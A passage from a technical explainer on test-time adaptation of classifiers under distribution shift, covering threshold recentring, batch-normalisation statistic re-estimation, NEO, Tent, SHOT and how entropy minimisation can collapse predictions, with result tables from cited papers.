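| MuSiQue | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.672 |
| HotpotQA | 0.711 | 0.513 | 0.574 | 0.684 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| TriviaQA | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.783 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.800 |

The correction learns from pairs of questions, so one question changes nothing and two supply only one pair. On average, adaptation starts to help at eight questions, but it takes only two on MuSiQue and more than 32 on HotpotQA. Adaptation never helps on TriviaQA, where the unadapted program did best and so had the least to correct. The threshold varies too much between datasets to assume that eight questions will be enough for another task.

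### When the class mix changes

Everything so far assumes that the average moved because the inputs did. Suppose instead that the zoom is fine but a motorway closes, and lorries now make up three quarters of the traffic. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the average rises from 0 to 1, exactly as if a knock to the zoom had shifted every input by 1. Recentring moves the threshold up to 1. But when most vehicles are lorries, a doubtful one is probably a lorry, so the threshold should move down, to −0.27. With an unlimited number of inputs, the error rates are:

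| Threshold | Zoom shifts every input by 1 | Lorries rise to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at 0 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Recentre to 1 | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Best possible | 2.3% (at 1) | 1.9% (at −0.27) |

Jhawar and Wang prove that, in this model, when only the class mix has changed, recentring on the true average always does worse than not recentring. With more inputs, we can estimate the average more precisely, but we still can't tell from them why it moved.

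Other statistics can distinguish the two changes. After the knock to the zoom, the values form two equal humps, at −1 and 3, with an overall variance of 5. After the motorway closure, the humps are still at −2 and 2, but one is three times as large as the other, and the variance is 4. A histogram of several hundred inputs would show the difference. With 16 inputs, the standard error of the variance is about 1, which is as large as the difference between the two variances.

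In *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, Jang and Chung (2024) analyse a similar model with four classes in two dimensions. When one class becomes more common, subtracting the overall average pushes its members towards the other classes, and most of those misclassified are assigned to the nearest one. They find the same pattern in a real network, which confused aeroplanes with ships and cats with dogs. Re-estimating the feature averages and variances gave lower accuracy than no adaptation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

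Averaging the model's predicted probabilities can show whether some classes have become more common, but Jang and Chung show that this check can fail when the imbalance is severe. They made one class more and more common and measured how far the average prediction was from an even split. The distance grew until that class was about 20 times as frequent as each of the others, then shrank at ratios above 50, although accuracy kept falling. The adapted network's predictions had become so uncertain that their average was nearly even. Average confidence kept falling as the imbalance grew, so they recommend tracking it along with the distance.

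### When the evidence cannot settle the choice

The zoom and the motorway are one case of a general problem. Jhawar and Wang consider any rule that chooses an action from a summary of the unlabelled inputs, such as their average or the entropy of the predictions. Suppose the summary has the same distribution in two situations, but the best action differs. The rule then chooses each action with the same probability in both situations, so its chances of being right in the two add up to at most one. If the situations are equally likely, the rule chooses the wrong action at least half the time. If a wrong choice adds at least Δ to the error, the average extra error is at least Δ/2.

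In one example, even knowing the full distribution of inputs doesn't help an operator choose between the source model and the adapted model. There are three kinds of input, which make up 45%, 25% and 30% of the total in both of two possible situations, A and B. The source model labels only the first kind positive, and the adapted model only the second. In A, 25% of the first kind and 67.5% of the second are actually positive. In B, the shares are 75% and 31.5%. The source model's error rate is 56% in A and 21% in B, while the adapted model's is 25% in A and 53% in B. Without labels, the operator can't tell A from B, however many inputs arrive. Any rule for choosing a model therefore has an error rate at least 15.6 percentage points above the better model's, averaged over the two situations.

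With few inputs, the problem can arise even if the two situations differ. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of the evidence is TV, the probability of choosing wrongly is at least (1 − TV)/2. A distance of 0.2 therefore means an error at least 40% of the time. If the rule sees all the inputs, the distance normally grows as more arrive, which lowers this minimum error. The distance stays at zero if the rule sees only a summary that leaves out the one thing that distinguishes the situations.

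The order of the inputs can change which action works best, though it is easy to overlook. Jhawar and Wang compared keeping the source model with four adaptation methods on CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 100 classes. They made 270 pairs of streams, with the same images in random order in one stream and in a correlated order in the other. The best of the five actions differed in 157 pairs, and 82 of those were what they call strong flips. On DomainNet-126, whose images include photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, it differed in 33 of 36 pairs, with 27 strong flips. This is probably because a correlated order gives each batch an uneven mix of classes even if the whole stream is balanced.

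On DomainNet-126, one selector was trained on summaries that ignore order and another on 11 numbers describing how the source model's outputs vary from one window of the stream to the next. In the 27 strong flips, the first selector never changed its choice, while the second always did. Over all 90 streams, the first picked the best action 46% of the time, no better than always keeping the source model, and the second picked it 93% of the time.

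That test was easier than it sounds because the selector had to do little more than recognise correlation. Keeping the source model was best in all 36 correlated streams, and a single method, ROID, was best in nearly all the random ones. Information about order helps only if order affects which action is best. On CIFAR-100-C streams with randomly varied conditions, a larger order-aware summary no longer had an advantage. Its choices lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.21 for a summary that ignored order.

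The best action can also depend on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C streams, the best action with batches of 20 differed from the best with batches of 200 in half the cases. An operator who chooses a method from results with batches of 200 may well have the wrong one for batches of 20.

### Recovery complexity

Recentring happens in one step, but other procedures change the model a little with every batch. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many batches these procedures need after a shift. Each step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce an unsupervised loss, such as the entropy of its predictions, on a batch of B unlabelled inputs. The target is the real loss, computed from the correct labels, at the parameters near the source model's that give the lowest unsupervised loss.

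The recovery complexity τ is the smallest number of steps such that, at every later step, the real loss exceeds the target by more than ε with probability at most q. The definition assumes the data stay stable after the shift. (Zhou and colleagues write δ for q and α for the λ below, but both letters have other meanings here.) A model can recover in this sense and still perform poorly, because the target is only what training on the unsupervised loss can achieve.

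The theory rests on an assumption of alignment. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Writing ψ for the unsupervised loss and ℓ for the real one, Zhou and colleagues require that, everywhere near the source model,

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ λ‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ.

If ζ is zero, a small enough step that lowers the unsupervised loss also lowers the real loss, and λ measures how strong that signal is. A positive ζ allows for some systematic error.

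With perfect alignment (ζ = 0), any procedure that sees only noisy gradients of the unsupervised loss needs a number of steps of at least the order of

C_φ/(Bλ²ε),

where C_φ is a correction for correlated inputs. The proof sets up two possible shifts, so far apart that no single model comes within ε of the target in both. The procedure has to tell them apart from its noisy gradients, and the evidence for doing so builds up only in proportion to τB/C_φ. For the simplest procedure, with one gradient step per batch, there is also an upper bound. It is the same expression multiplied by log((D + ε)/ε), where D is the largest shift allowed. Larger shifts add little because each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining excess loss.

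The number of inputs needed is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size B, and B cancels out of the result. In a one-parameter simulation with alignment λ = 0.2, recovery took about 324 steps with batches of one, 19 with batches of 16 and 6 with batches of 64, which is between 300 and 400 inputs each time. Alignment had a much larger effect. With batches of 16, recovery took 4 steps (64 inputs) at λ = 0.5 and 322 steps (about 5,200 inputs) at λ = 0.05.

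The two bounds match only under conditions stated later in the paper. The full upper bound is also divided by q, the permitted failure probability, so reducing q from 10% to 1% raises the upper bound more than tenfold but the lower bound by only half. The upper bound also requires ζ to be small, at most proportional to λεq. Zhou and colleagues' theorem shows that this condition is enough for the simple procedure, but not that every procedure needs it, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that no algorithm can guarantee recovery otherwise.

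Another condition limits the batch size to C_φσ²/G², where σ² now bounds the variance of a single input's gradient and G bounds its length. Since the variance can't exceed G², the batch can have at most C_φ inputs when σ² is a tight bound. This limit probably comes from the proof, because recovery in the simulation kept getting faster as batches grew well beyond that size.

### Effective batch size

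The correction C_φ comes from the variance of an average of correlated inputs. Zhou and colleagues measure dependence by how much knowledge of the past can change the probability of any event i steps later, and assume that this is at most ϱ^i for some decay parameter ϱ below one. The correlation between two inputs i steps apart is then at most 2ϱ^(i/2). Adding these limits over all pairs in the batch gives a variance of at most C_φ times the value for independent inputs, with

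C_φ = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ).

A batch of B correlated inputs therefore counts as B/C_φ independent ones. If ϱ is 0.25, then √ϱ is 0.5 and C_φ is 5, so 64 inputs count as about 13. The same correction applies to the average used in recentring. In the toy example, this correction raises the critical shift for 64 inputs from 0.28 to 0.63.

This is a worst case, because at ϱ = 0.25 the limit on the correlation between neighbours is 1, which allows them to be identical. If the correlation were 0.5 between neighbours and halved with each further step, 64 inputs would count as about 21. The decay parameter is also hard to estimate, since it has to cover every possible event. Correlations in the features the procedure uses are easier to measure and give a less pessimistic figure.

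### What the assumptions leave out

The Gaussian model has one feature, two classes and a shift that moves everything equally. A network has thousands of features, and changing an early layer changes the input to every later layer. Jhawar and Wang describe their model as a study of a mechanism, not a literal model of every adaptation method. The 1/√n pattern is likely to hold for other methods that rely on averages, but the figure of 0.56 for 16 inputs is unlikely to.

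Recovery complexity covers a wider range of procedures, but it requires the parameters to stay near the source model and the unsupervised loss to be bowl-shaped there, with a single lowest point. Entropy may not have this shape. A network can reduce entropy almost to zero by confidently giving every input the same label, a failure known as collapse, which the theory assumes does not happen. The theory corrects for correlation within a batch but treats each new batch as a fresh, unbiased sample, although consecutive batches from a video stream often show the same objects.

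Zhou and colleagues checked the alignment assumption on real networks with Tent, a method that adjusts a few of a network's parameters to lower entropy. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a large photograph collection, they made the order of the images more and more correlated:

| Order of images | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
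| Weakly correlated | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| More correlated | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| Strongly correlated | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

So correlation can reverse the direction of the signal, as it did in the last row, as well as shrink the effective batch. In that case the theory doesn't guarantee recovery, however many inputs arrive. Alignment predicted the size of the gain less well across datasets. It was 0.066 on CIFAR-10-C, where Tent gained 23 points, and 0.705 on CIFAR-100-C, where Tent gained 14. Measuring alignment also requires labels, because the real loss depends on them, so an operator with only unlabelled pictures can't check whether the assumption holds.

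## Adapting by re-estimating feature averages and variances

Many image classifiers store the averages and variances of thousands of internal features, measured during training. An operator can replace all of these with values computed from the new pictures, without labels or retraining, whereas recentring a threshold replaces only one average.

### What a batch normalisation layer computes

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, each of which produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each position in the picture. A batch normalisation layer puts every channel on a standard scale before the next layer uses it. For a value z in a channel with mean μ and variance σ², it computes

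γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where γ and β are constants learned in training and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch, and the layer keeps a running average of each. After training, it normally uses these stored values for every input.

Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. Leaving out γ and β, the layer turns the values 2, 10 and 18 into −2, 0 and 2, and the later layers learn to work with that range. Fog halves every value and adds 8, which gives 9, 13 and 17. With the stored statistics, the layer turns these into −0.25, 0.75 and 1.75, which are higher on average and closer together than in training. If the layer instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the foggy values, which are 13 and 2, it produces −2, 0 and 2 again.

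The correction is exact in this example because the fog rescales the whole channel uniformly, but it cannot recover details that the fog has hidden. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced the replacement as AdaBN in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*. They found that statistics from a single batch of 64 images were enough to beat the unadapted network.

More elaborate methods often re-estimate feature averages and variances too. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) attributes most of their gain on networks with batch normalisation to this step. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10-C tests, Tent, which adds training to re-estimation, gained only 1.1 points more than re-estimation alone.

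### Mixing test statistics with training statistics

With few inputs, the new means and variances are noisy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore treat the training statistics as if they came from N extra inputs, or pseudo-samples. If the training mean is μ_s and the n test inputs have a mean of μ̂_t, the layer uses

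μ̄ = (Nμ_s + nμ̂_t)/(N + n),

and it mixes the variances with the same weights. Setting N to zero discards the training statistics, while a very large N amounts to keeping the source model.

To study the choice of N, they measure how far the mixed statistics are from the true ones for the new data. Their measure is the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two normal distributions is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Let σ_s and σ_t be the true standard deviations before and after the shift, and δ the shift in the mean. For n independent, normally distributed values, their Proposition 1 shows that the expected distance is at least

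L = (σ_t − √((Nσ_s² + (n − 1)σ_t²)/(N + n)))² + (N²δ² + nσ_t²)/(N + n)².

The first term comes from the error in the standard deviation. In the second, N²δ² is the cost of relying on an out-of-date mean, and nσ_t² is the cost of chance error in the new one. With standard deviations of 1, a shift of 0.5 and eight inputs, the values are:

| | N = 0 | N = 4 | N = 16 | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
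| Lower bound L | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Exact expected distance | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The lower bound is least accurate at N = 0, where it leaves out much of the harm from a noisy standard deviation. Of the values shown, four pseudo-samples work best on both measures.

If we ignore the first term and write σ for both standard deviations, setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives N = σ²/δ², whatever n is. The remaining error is then σ²/(n + N), which is the error we would get from n + N test inputs without the training statistics. In the example, N = 1/0.25 = 4, so using eight foggy pictures with the training statistics gives the same error as using twelve without them.

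The operator doesn't know δ, but a rough guess at N still helps. By the same formula, mixing beats keeping the training mean whenever δ is above σ/√(n + 2N). With eight inputs, this critical shift is 0.16σ for N = 16 and 0.35σ for N = 0. The latter is one standard error, the same as for recentring a threshold. A prior therefore makes adaptation safer when the shift is mild, but it slows the correction of large shifts. With eight inputs, using N = 16 is worse than discarding the training mean once δ exceeds 0.5σ.

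### Error by number of inputs on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues tested the rule in 2020 on ImageNet-C, mainly with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of the time. Their measure was the mean corruption error, which divides the network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. AlexNet itself scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 without adaptation and 62.2 with statistics from all 50,000 images of each corruption. With fewer images the scores were:

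| Images used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pseudo-sample | 117.8 | 98.1 | 81.1 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 63.3 |
| Best N tested | 71.4 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| Value of best N | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Without a prior, adaptation needed about eight images to beat the source model. Even with one pseudo-sample, 32 images brought 84% of the full improvement and 64 brought 92%. With a good prior, a single image was useful. One image can be enough because a channel has a value at every position, so each image supplies many values, though they are far from independent.

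The best N rises with the number of images, which the formula σ²/δ² doesn't predict. From 16 images upwards, the best mixture is about two parts training statistics to one part new ones. If chance error were the only reason to keep the training statistics, their best share would shrink as the number of images grew. They must help in some other way too, perhaps because the later layers learned to work with them. The best N beats N = 1 by 6.5 points with eight images but by only 1.7 with 64, so the choice of N matters less with more images.

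Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for fewer than 32 images, so an operator with 30 images could reasonably start with N = 32 or 64. They found that N = 0 works well with about 100 images or more.

In later tests on CIFAR-10-C by Guha Majumdar and Saha, the gain from re-estimation depended strongly on the type of corruption. At the highest severity, re-estimation raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%. Across all severities, it gained 26 points on noise and 14 on blur, but less than 5 on the weather group, which includes fog. The source model was already fairly accurate on weather, so it had less to gain. Accuracy rose with each increase in batch size, from 32 to 128 to 512. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives 200 as a common batch size for CIFAR-10-C.

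### Shifts that re-estimation does not correct

Re-estimation works when the same shift affects all the inputs. Schneider and colleagues also shuffled the ImageNet-C corruptions together, so that one batch could contain noisy, blurred and foggy pictures. Adaptation then lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because the average over such a batch doesn't describe any of its pictures well. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* warns that mixed batches can make the method counter-productive. Pooling 30 pictures from a foggy morning with 30 from a rainy night may therefore be worse than using either set alone, even though it doubles the sample.

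Re-estimation also brought no gain on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles the original. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ResNet-50 nearly always gets wrong, the error rate stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the network relies on the wrong features for these photographs, which rescaling cannot correct.

The gains also disappeared in models pretrained on very large datasets. Adaptation improved a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 66.6 to 56.7 when it had been trained on ImageNet alone. The same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images scored 51.7 without adaptation and 51.6 with it, and a bigger version worsened from 45.7 to 47.3. An operator whose classifier was pretrained on that scale shouldn't expect the improvements that ResNet-50 showed in 2020.

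### Few inputs contain few classes

A batch of two pictures contains at most two classes. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* that this lack of variety, more than the number of pictures, makes statistics from small batches inaccurate. A channel that responds to large flat surfaces has a high average in a batch of lorries and a low one in a batch of cars, whatever the weather. The layer subtracts that average, which removes part of the difference between lorries and cars along with the effect of the fog.

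If K classes are equally common and the inputs are independent, n inputs contain K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ) different classes on average. With ten classes, that is 1.9 for two inputs and 8.1 for 16. (Su and colleagues give 1.82 for two inputs because their formula treats every possible tally of classes as equally likely, which isn't true of independent draws.)

For independent inputs, however, the standard error already allows for an uneven class mix, so variety isn't a separate source of error. The class mix caused four fifths of the variance in the example with cars and lorries, and that part shrinks with n like the rest. A good estimate also doesn't have to cover most of the classes. Sixty-four random ImageNet pictures contain only about 62 of the 1,000 classes, but that many pictures were enough to give ResNet-50 most of its gain.

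Lack of variety becomes a separate problem when the inputs arrive in some order. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that if one class arrives in a long run, the averages and variances of even a large batch reflect that class instead of the shift. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images first, which an operator can do with stored pictures but not with a live stream. Shuffling also can't help if all 30 pictures show the same convoy of lorries.

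### Running averages for very small batches

A device with little memory may have to process its pictures one or two at a time. Su and colleagues let each batch benefit from earlier ones through a moving average,

μᵢ = m × (mean of batch i) + (1 − m)μᵢ₋₁,

with the same rule for the variance. A smaller m gives a longer memory. If we count only the batches with more than a tenth of the newest batch's weight, m = 0.1 covers 21 batches and m = 0.01 covers 229. Their method picks m from four values by a compromise: it should cover about as many classes as a training batch did, but no more old data than necessary.

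They tested it on a stream in which 15 corruptions follow one another. The table gives error rates in percent. Without adaptation, the error rates were 43.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.5% on CIFAR-100-C.

| Batch size | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, current batch only | 20.4 | 20.8 | 23.1 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, moving average | 20.4 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
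| CIFAR-100-C, current batch only | 35.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, moving average | 35.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 52.8 |

On CIFAR-10-C, normalizing with statistics from the current batch alone gave a lower error than the source model with only two images. Four images were not enough to improve on the source model on CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, the error was 83.1% with four images and 82.0% without adaptation. With a single image, the error is close to random guessing, because the normalization layer subtracts the image's own average from each channel, and those averages carry much of the information about what the image shows.

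The good results with tiny batches still require more than one or two pictures in total. At m = 0.01 and a batch size of one, the moving average draws on about 229 pictures. Su and colleagues report that performance can be poor early in a stream and that they initially paid little attention to the total amount of data. An operator with 30 stored pictures and enough memory does better by processing them as one batch.

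Their full method also mixes the training statistics back in, with a weight of up to one half, which cut the error at a batch size of one from 52.8% to 39.3% on CIFAR-100-C. The method gives the training statistics more weight in layers where the new distribution appears further from the old one, whereas the formula N = σ²/δ² gives them less weight as the shift grows. Both rules can be sensible, because the formula assumes that the shift is known. When the shift is estimated from few inputs, it can also appear large because of noise, and the new estimate should then get less weight.

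Averaging the variances of tiny batches also underestimates the true variance. For a pair of independent values, the variance around the pair's own mean is on average only half the true variance, because it misses the differences between pairs. *NanoAdapt* (Zhao, Li and Huang, 2024) avoids this by keeping running averages of z and z² and calculating the variance as the average of z² minus the square of the average of z. It gives each new batch a weight of 0.02, which makes the result about as precise as a plain average over 99 batches.

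NanoAdapt also has parts meant for methods that retrain the network as they go. When the weights change, old averages go out of date, so it estimates how much the latest change would have altered them and adds the difference. These are the error rates, in percent, when ResNet-50 only re-estimates its statistics:

| | Source model | Batches of 10 | Batches of 10, NanoAdapt | Batches of 1 | Batches of 1, NanoAdapt |
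|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 18.3 | 19.2 | 12.5 | 90.0 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.8 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 99.0 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 73.5 | 64.5 | 56.7 | 99.95 | 61.4 |

NanoAdapt does nearly as well with batches of ten as with large batches. With single images, it clearly beats the source model on ImageNet-C but does slightly worse on both CIFAR sets, although the paper's text states that it does better there. NanoAdapt needs a long stream of test inputs, as does the moving average of Su and colleagues.

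### Subtracting one average from the final features

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, normally have no batch normalisation. They use layer normalisation, which rescales each input by that input's own mean and variance, so there are no stored training statistics to replace. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, a paper they revised in 2026, adapt such a network just before its last step. By then ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, has reduced the picture to a list h of 768 features, from which a linear classifier computes a score for each class. NEO keeps a running mean h̄ of these features over all the test inputs so far and computes the scores as

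W(h − h̄) + b,

where W and b are the classifier's unchanged weights and constants.

Neural collapse justifies subtracting the whole mean rather than only the part due to the shift. In this pattern, which appears late in training, the features of each class gather around a class centre, and the centres spread out evenly around a common point. Under the theory's assumptions, including equally common classes, that point is zero, so the whole mean of the new features is due to the shift.

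The assumptions hold only roughly in real networks, but the approximation works almost as well as the exact correction. Murphy and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of clean images and those of the same images with added noise. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It averaged −0.44 before correction. Subtracting the true shift in the mean raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the whole mean raised it to 0.49.

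On ImageNet-C, adapting ViT-Base on a single image raised accuracy on other images by 1.5 points. Adapting on 512 images raised it from 55.6% to 59.2%, the best average among the eight adaptation methods compared. The abstract gives the same two figures for 64 images. The figures should be similar for both, since the results for different sample sizes show very little gain after the first 64 images. With 512 adaptation images, accuracy on the remaining ones varied by only 0.13 points between batch sizes of 1 and 64.

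A mean estimated from a single image can help classify only other images. If the first batch is one image, h̄ equals h, so their difference is zero and the scores equal the constants b, whatever the image shows. An operator who processes images one at a time should reclassify the first few once the mean has settled.

Murphy and colleagues also adapted on 50 images from one class, and accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than 3 points. Adapting on 50 images from 50 classes worked about as well. The formula helps explain why images of one class can improve accuracy on the others. Subtracting h̄ lowers each class's score by the corresponding entry of Wh̄, which is the same for every image. When all the adaptation images show one class, that class's score is lowered too much, while the other classes' scores mainly get the correction for the shift.

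Penalising one class has little effect on overall accuracy when there are 1,000 classes, but it could have a large effect when there are four. If all 30 foggy pictures showed lorries, NEO would make the classifier less likely to label anything a lorry. The result for 999 classes excludes the penalised class, so it doesn't show that images from one class are enough for the roadside camera.

NEO needs few samples because every input contributes to the same estimate. A method that uses n inputs to estimate a separate centre for each of C classes has only about n/C inputs per class. With 512 random images and 1,000 classes, about 600 classes have no image, and most of the others have only one. T3A, which estimates class centres this way, scored 55.2% on ImageNet-C with 512 images, slightly below the unadapted model.

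The advantage depends on the number of classes. If w is the variance of a feature within a class and v is the variance between the class averages, the shared mean has a variance of (v + w)/n and a class mean has a variance of about Cw/n. The shared mean is more precise if v is less than (C − 1)w, which is nearly certain with 1,000 classes. In the example with cars and lorries, v is 4, w is 1 and C is 2, so separate means would be more precise if the operator knew which pictures showed lorries. Without labels, the operator has to rely on the classifier's predictions, and mistakes in those predictions distort both means.

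A single shared vector also corrects less than re-estimating every layer. ResNet-50 has about 26,500 batch-normalised channels, each with its own mean and variance. In a test with 512 images per corruption, NEO raised this network's accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, and re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics as well raised it to 31.5%. The difference was larger in fog, where accuracy was 29.6% for the source model, 33.0% for NEO and 56.1% for re-estimation. But re-estimation lowered accuracy on five of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, while NEO didn't lower it on any.

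NEO still has to estimate its centre from test inputs. OriTTA, a method by Hwang and colleagues, calculates a centre from the source model before any test inputs arrive. For each class, it starts from random pixels and creates an image that the classifier confidently assigns to that class. It then chooses a point near the average features of these images where the class scores are close together. This centre has no sampling error from the test inputs, but it also contains no information about the shift. OriTTA therefore has to train the network's normalisation layers on the test images, using the network's own predictions to decide where each image's features should go.

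## Adapting by training on the model's own predictions

Re-estimating averages and variances can only rescale the features a network already computes. If the network has to use its features differently in fog, it needs further training, which normally requires labels. Some adaptation methods instead train the network on its own predictions for the new pictures. These methods can correct more kinds of shift than rescaling does, but they also train the network on its wrong predictions.

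### Entropy minimisation

Tent, the method that most later ones build on, trains a network to be more certain. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities p₁, …, p_C is H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, which is zero when one class has all the probability. On a network with batch normalisation, Tent works as follows:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled inputs, normalise each channel with the batch's own mean and variance, and compute the predictions.
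2. Average the entropy of these predictions.
3. Work out how that average depends on the constants γ and β in each normalisation layer, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers it. All other weights stay fixed.
4. Carry the new γ and β over to the next batch.

Suppose a model gives a foggy picture probabilities of 0.80 for lorry, 0.12 for bus, 0.05 for van and 0.03 for car, so the entropy H is 0.69. A gradient step that lowers the entropy changes the raw output for class k in proportion to p_k(ln p_k + H), which is +0.37 for lorry, −0.17 for bus, −0.12 for van and −0.08 for car. These values depend only on the predicted probabilities, so the step favours lorry even if the picture shows a bus.

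This can still help, as the earlier model of cars and lorries shows. Their log-lengths form two humps, at −2 and 2. If the classifier switches sharply from "car" to "lorry" at its threshold, only vehicles near the threshold have uncertain predictions, so the average entropy is roughly proportional to the density of vehicles there. Minimising the entropy therefore moves the threshold to where vehicles are scarce. If a change of zoom shifts everything by less than about 2, the threshold moves to the valley between the humps, which is the correct place for it. After a larger shift, the old threshold lies outside both humps, and it moves further out until every vehicle gets the same label.

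Minimising entropy also works for the motorway closure. When lorries make up three quarters of the traffic, the valley moves to −0.37, close to the best threshold of −0.27. A threshold set at the valley gives an error rate of 2.0%, compared with 11.9% for recentring.

The drawback is that only vehicles near the threshold have much effect on the entropy, whereas recentring uses the length of every vehicle. After a shift of 1, about 6% of vehicles, or two pictures out of 30, lie within a quarter of a unit of the old threshold. With a batch of one, training moves the threshold away from that vehicle, which makes the existing prediction more confident.

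### Pseudo-labels

SHOT changes more of the network than Tent does. It keeps the final classifier fixed and trains the layers before it, which produce the features. In its original form, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the features and the predictions for all the adaptation inputs.
2. Find a centre for each class by averaging the features, weighting each input by the probability that the network gives to that class.
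3. Label every input with the class of the nearest centre, then recompute the centres from those labels and assign the labels again. These are the pseudo-labels.
4. Train the feature layers to predict the pseudo-labels, while also lowering the entropy of each prediction and raising the entropy of the average prediction.

The centres let SHOT correct some of the classifier's errors. For example, fog may make many buses look slightly more like lorries than buses to the classifier. If the features of these buses are still closer to each other than to those of the lorries, step 3 can label the buses correctly.

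The last part of step 4 guards against giving every input the same label. The two entropy terms add up to the average of H(pᵢ) minus H(p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction. With a single input, p̄ is that input's own prediction, so the terms cancel and the network learns only from the pseudo-label. With a few inputs, the second term lowers the loss when the network spreads them over different classes, even if they all belong to one class, such as lorries.

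*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in batches of 64, using a simpler version of SHOT that takes its pseudo-labels from confident predictions. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, SHOT raised accuracy from 41.8% to 48.8% and Tent raised it to 42.1%. On CivilComments, where a model has to recognise toxic comments, SHOT lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group from 55.4% to 13.9%. Toxic comments are a minority there, so SHOT's push towards evenly spread predictions may have caused the drop. The results are optimistic for every method, because Liu and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on labelled data, which an operator without labels can't do.

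### How errors build up into collapse

If the foggy picture with 0.80 for lorry actually shows a bus, the training step makes the wrong prediction more confident. Since γ and β apply to every input, the step also tends to raise the lorry score of other foggy buses. The network then labels some of those buses as lorries, and training on them in later batches tends to raise the lorry score further. If this continues, the network predicts only a few classes.

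Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, measured the early part of this process on 10,000 noisy images from CIFAR-100-C, 100 from each class. They counted how often the network predicted each class and subtracted the smallest count from the largest:

| | Largest minus smallest count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 956 | 27.0% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 122 | 58.0% |
| Statistics and entropy minimisation | 270 | 62.2% |
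| The same, with rare classes weighted more | 122 | 63.9% |

Entropy minimisation more than doubled the imbalance while accuracy was still rising. An operator who watches only for a drop in accuracy or confidence would miss this warning. The method in the last row weights inputs using a running count of predicted classes. An input assigned to a class the model has predicted often counts for less in the training step, which slows the feedback.

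Over longer streams, the feedback can ruin the model's accuracy. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested ETA, a relative of Tent that skips uncertain inputs, on ImageNet pictures whose corruption changes gradually over millions of images. On the hardest version, ETA averaged 0.3% accuracy, against 1.3% for the unadapted network. Resetting ETA from time to time raised its accuracy to between 10% and 17%, so the pictures did contain useful information.

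Further entropy minimisation doesn't undo a collapse. With two classes, each input pushes the network towards more confidence, with a strength proportional to |z|p(1−p), where z is the difference between the raw outputs and p is the probability of one class. The push is strongest when the network is 82% confident. At 99.9% it is about a thirtieth as strong, but in the same direction.

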